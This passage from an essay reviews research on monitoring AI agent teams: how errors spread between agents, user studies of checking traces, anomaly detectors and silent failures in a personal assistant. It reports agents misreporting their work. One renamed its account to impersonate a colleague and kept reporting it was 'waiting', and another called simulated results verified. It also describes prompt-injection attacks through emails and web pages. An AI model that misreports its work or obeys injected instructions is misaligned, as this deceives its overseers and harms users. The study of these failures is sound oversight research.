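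Zhou, Zhang and colleagues studied such errors in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) by disturbing the messages between agents. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, 21% of the resulting failures produced no immediate signal. Under these faults, teams that passed work down a line or a hierarchy completed only about 3% of their tasks, while teams without a hierarchy completed 53% because the information could still arrive by another route.

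More routes do not help if the agents lead each other into the same mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Many errors appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers, and agents in a correct minority sometimes switched to the majority's wrong answer. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they can share an error, just as a faulty sensor can mislead both a detector and the operator who checks the sensor's readings.

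#### Errors that start early

Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. In the larger of their two collections, the error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its effect became visible much later. A person monitoring the agents who notices the problem may therefore have to search most of the record of the run to find the cause.

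They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Each report looked harmless, and a monitor would have had to compare the reports with the earlier steps to see that a reply was unlikely.

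In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of these, the evidence had reached an agent that either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

These figures do not show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because they cover only failed runs. An agent that noticed the evidence and corrected its error would probably have succeeded. An AI model did all the classifying, and no person checked a sample of its work. In 59% of the runs that people had labeled earlier, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the human label, though the model and the people were answering slightly different questions.

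In 25 of 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter stopped the planning agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. These cases were found by a separate text search, which did not depend on the model's judgement. A monitor who saw only the final answer could not have detected the problem.

### Three studies of one agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people check the work of a web-browsing agent and whether a better display would help. They ran three studies, each with 12 people who worked at a large technology company and had some familiarity with AI agents.

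#### Small errors in a long record

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They had to add a particular pizza to a basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out the savings from aquarium passes. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors. Participants and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the passes in ten of twelve.

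Most of the errors were easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state, which affected the price.

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the result. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

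The study also shows why it can be hard to say what counts as an error. One participant knew the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. Others changed what they wanted after seeing the first results. A detector that compared the output with the original request would raise alerts about some results the user was happy with.

#### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

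In the second study, the researchers tested three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Specification |
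|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A sensible plan is some evidence of a good answer, but an agent can visit the right website and still read the wrong price. The flowchart showed the plan clearly but left out much of the detail where such errors occur.

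However, the table cannot show that the specification was the best design. Each figure in the first row is based on about 23 judgements, so the flowchart and the specification differ by six judgements. Each design was tested on its own set of tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier. The specification also took longer to use, partly because people who felt lost went back to the full trace.

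#### The redesigned display

In the third study, 12 new participants judged four finished tasks with a copy of the original display and four with a redesigned one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The redesigned display kept the full trace and added lists of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross.

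The published averages make it possible to work out how many judgements of each kind people made.

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All judgements correct | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
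| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. Accuracy rose by 0.18, which they do not consider a meaningful improvement. People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, and the gain came from two right answers that they had rejected with the original display.

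People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds sooner with the redesigned display (*g* = −0.65). Across all tasks, the difference was only 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29). The links probably helped people find the relevant passage faster, but only if they would have found the error anyway.

More worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident with the redesigned display (*g* = 0.85). With the original display, they were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubts gave some indication of what to recheck. This difference disappeared with the redesigned display.

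The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. The redesigned display therefore sometimes gave wrong advice, much like the aids that cause commission errors. One participant said the tick made the system look completely certain.

#### What 12 people can show

Studies of this size are good at finding problems. If three of 12 people overlook an invented price, the display clearly allows that mistake, and their comments help explain why. But such studies cannot establish how often people make the mistake in ordinary work, especially when the researchers have picked tasks that cause errors.

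Small studies also measure improvements imprecisely. When 12 people each use both displays, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the redesign could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for the faster error finding runs from about −1.5 to 0.1, which includes zero. The interval for confidence after a miss runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

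Those last two intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people. It also compares only the cases in which people caught or missed an error, and the tasks in those cases may have differed between displays.

The results suggest that the redesign can make people more confident without making them more accurate, but a larger study is needed to confirm this. The redesign would also need software to produce the lists, and that software might add mistakes of its own. The agent used GPT-5, now an old model, and newer agents may make fewer errors of other kinds.

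### Silent defects in code

The coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, with 36 participants, shows in more detail where checking fails. Two of each participant's six tasks contained a silent defect that passed the required checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers used the participants' messages, tests and edits to work out what had gone wrong each time.

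| What happened when a silent defect remained | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not in a way that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. A participant could make a general request that the agent "check" its code without anyone thinking of the refund test.

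Participants had done more than the minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, so a reminder to check would have helped in few of them. A display listing the requirements that the checks had not covered might help more. The researchers suggest this but did not test it.

Programming skill seems to matter more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who seldom used them. Success also depended on the defect, as participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

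#### Signs that someone is checking

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Taking longer on a task is not a reliable sign of careful checking. Someone who finds a defect then has to fix it, which may account for some of the extra time. Eye movements and heart signals did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

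#### After a visible failure

Two other tasks contained a defect that made the checks fail visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when they came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This suggests that a failure makes people more careful only very briefly, much as the effect of a burst of planted targets fades within a few dozen images. But the evidence is weak, because only six people contributed to the second figure. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

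Participants recognised 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. They were about as likely as before to do some extra checking, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion of the tasks, which one participant described.

### Detectors for teams of agents

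Software can search a trace much faster than a person. Detectors for teams of agents look for unusual behaviour in the agents' messages to each other and their tool use, and some also name a cause. In the terms used for dashboards, they turn a mirroring display into an alerting or advising one.

#### Following the routes between agents

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a team of agents as a graph, in which each agent or tool is a point and each message or use of a tool is an arrow. Before the team starts work, a language model uses descriptions of the agents' roles to list normal and suspicious routes through the graph. Security experts then correct the list.

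During a run, the software adds each event to the graph. Other AI models check individual agents and messages for signs of trouble, such as hidden instructions in an email. The software also compares the route so far with the list of suspicious routes. If it finds a match, it checks the agents and messages along that route again, with a lower threshold for flagging a problem. Similarly, the plant operator needs less evidence to report a pump that has already triggered an alert.

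The software can raise alerts at three levels:

- The team's final result does not fit the task.
- A particular agent or tool has misbehaved.
- Several steps, each of them harmless alone, have caused a problem together. This alert includes the route and where it started.

If a route looks suspicious but the checks find nothing wrong with any agent or message on it, a person has to decide. That person will therefore tend to get the cases that are hardest to classify automatically.

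He and colleagues tried the system on an email assistant with separate agents for sorting, summarising and answering messages. In one attack, an email with hidden instructions caused the answering agent to send false information in the user's name. Harmless emails can take the same route through the agents, so the detector also had to examine the content. The detector caught this attack, another aimed at the user's private information, and one on Magentic-One.

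These tests show that the method can work. But the researchers created the email attacks themselves, and the case studies do not report the hit and false-alarm rates an organisation would need to choose a threshold.

#### Learning what is normal

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) looks for unusual runs without needing a list of suspicious routes. The software logs when each agent starts and finishes, what it writes and which tools it uses. It then trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct these records, using about 2,000 healthy runs of the same application. The network reconstructs familiar behaviour well, so the software treats a large error as a sign that the run is unusual and raises an alert.

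One version of the network uses measurements such as duration and the number of tool calls, another uses the meaning of the agents' text, and a third combines them. After an alert, one language model classifies the failure or labels the alert a false alarm. A second model tries to identify the agent where the problem began.

The table shows the combined version's results before these language models reviewed its alerts. Half of the runs in each test contained a failure.

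| Type of failure | Failures flagged | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| Harmful instructions in the user's request | 84% | 24% |
| Harmful instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| False information in the agents' database | 61% | 65% |

The detector was good at picking up web pages that sent agents into loops, which made the runs visibly unusual. It did slightly worse than guessing on false information in a database, probably because the agents behaved quite normally while using that information. The version that used only the text did better on false information, flagging 71% of failures and 28% of healthy runs.

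These tests used seven failure scenarios, three of which involved harmful instructions in the user's request. On average, the combined version flagged 77% of failures and 27% of healthy runs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35. If one run in 100 failed, fewer than 3% of alerts would be correct. The first language model removes about 60% of the false alarms on average, but most alerts would still be false.

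That model also tends to mislabel deliberate attacks as invented facts. This can lead to the wrong response, because a monitor who believes that an agent made something up may just run the task again while the attacker's instructions are still on the web page or in the database.

#### Cheap checks on each step

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a detector that learns from healthy runs and checks each step in less than a thousandth of a second. It was good at detecting agents that repeated themselves or drifted from their goal, but it caught at most 20% of failures in which an agent had received the wrong document.

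After training on one model's runs, the detector could not distinguish another model's failed runs from its healthy ones, and it raised alarms in 75% of the healthy runs. It worked again once Dubey recalibrated it on the second model. An organisation that changes its agents' model therefore cannot assume that the old error rates still apply.

For some tasks, a simpler check worked better than the trained detector. Dubey's software recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the figures the agent had received. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, although with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. The trained detector caught 54% of failures and raised alarms in 17% of healthy runs. The check is also easy for a person to verify, but it works only when the right answer can be calculated from recorded figures.

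#### Whether the alerts help anyone

All these scores measure how well the software detects failures. They do not show whether a human monitor finds more problems with the alerts than without them, or finds problems in time to act.

Solomon and colleagues asked experts to rate the explanations that accompany alerts, and the ratings were favourable. But the experts judged the explanations knowing the correct cause of each failure, whereas someone monitoring agents has to decide whether to believe an explanation without knowing the cause. Experience with displays that give advice suggests that a fluent explanation of the wrong cause could do real harm.

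A useful experiment would have people review the same agent runs with the trace alone, with alerts added, and with both alerts and explanations added. Some alerts and explanations would be wrong, and most runs would have no problems. The researchers would count the problems people found and the problem-free runs they stopped, and measure how long each decision took.

Detecting a problem may also achieve little if the response is poor. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool had pointed out a problem. Agents often responded by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. That is almost inevitable in a sample of only failed runs, but the traces show a common pattern in which the team changed its next action but still based it on the same false assumption, so the problem returned.

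### Failures that people noticed in use

The evidence from everyday use is less controlled but covers failures that nobody planted. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and sends the results to its owner. The system had 4,286 automatic tests and another 827 checks on its configuration and behaviour. In about eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while all the automatic indicators looked normal. These incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

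People found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the system's output. The clues were often simple, such as a missing digest or one that seemed shallow.

In one incident, a stray character caused an error, and the error message ended up in the notes a language model was meant to analyse. The model wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant delivered it as a normal digest. Each part of the software had done roughly what its tests required.

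In another case, the assistant saved some notes in a file that the surrounding software used as a control file. For 13 hours, it answered every message with a code that the software deleted, so the user received nothing. The checks still showed all the components running.

The checks had faults too. Because of a mismatch in a configuration file, 67 of them had run no code for months and passed every time. Nobody noticed until a planted violation failed to trigger an alert, which is a good reason to test detectors with known problems from time to time.

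Wu counted only incidents that the automatic tests had missed, so the 70% figure does not mean that people are better than tests in general. The figure is also an estimate for one system, and the person who classified the incidents had built it and used it every day. An owner who knows what the digest normally looks like has an advantage over a supervisor who receives work from many unfamiliar agents.

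Casual inspection of the output also failed for weeks to catch a weekly review that contained little more than leftover headings. Wu later set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, without fixing anything, and added a language model to criticise the previous day's output. The model found some real problems, including an invented claim, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut short, because it had received only part of that text.
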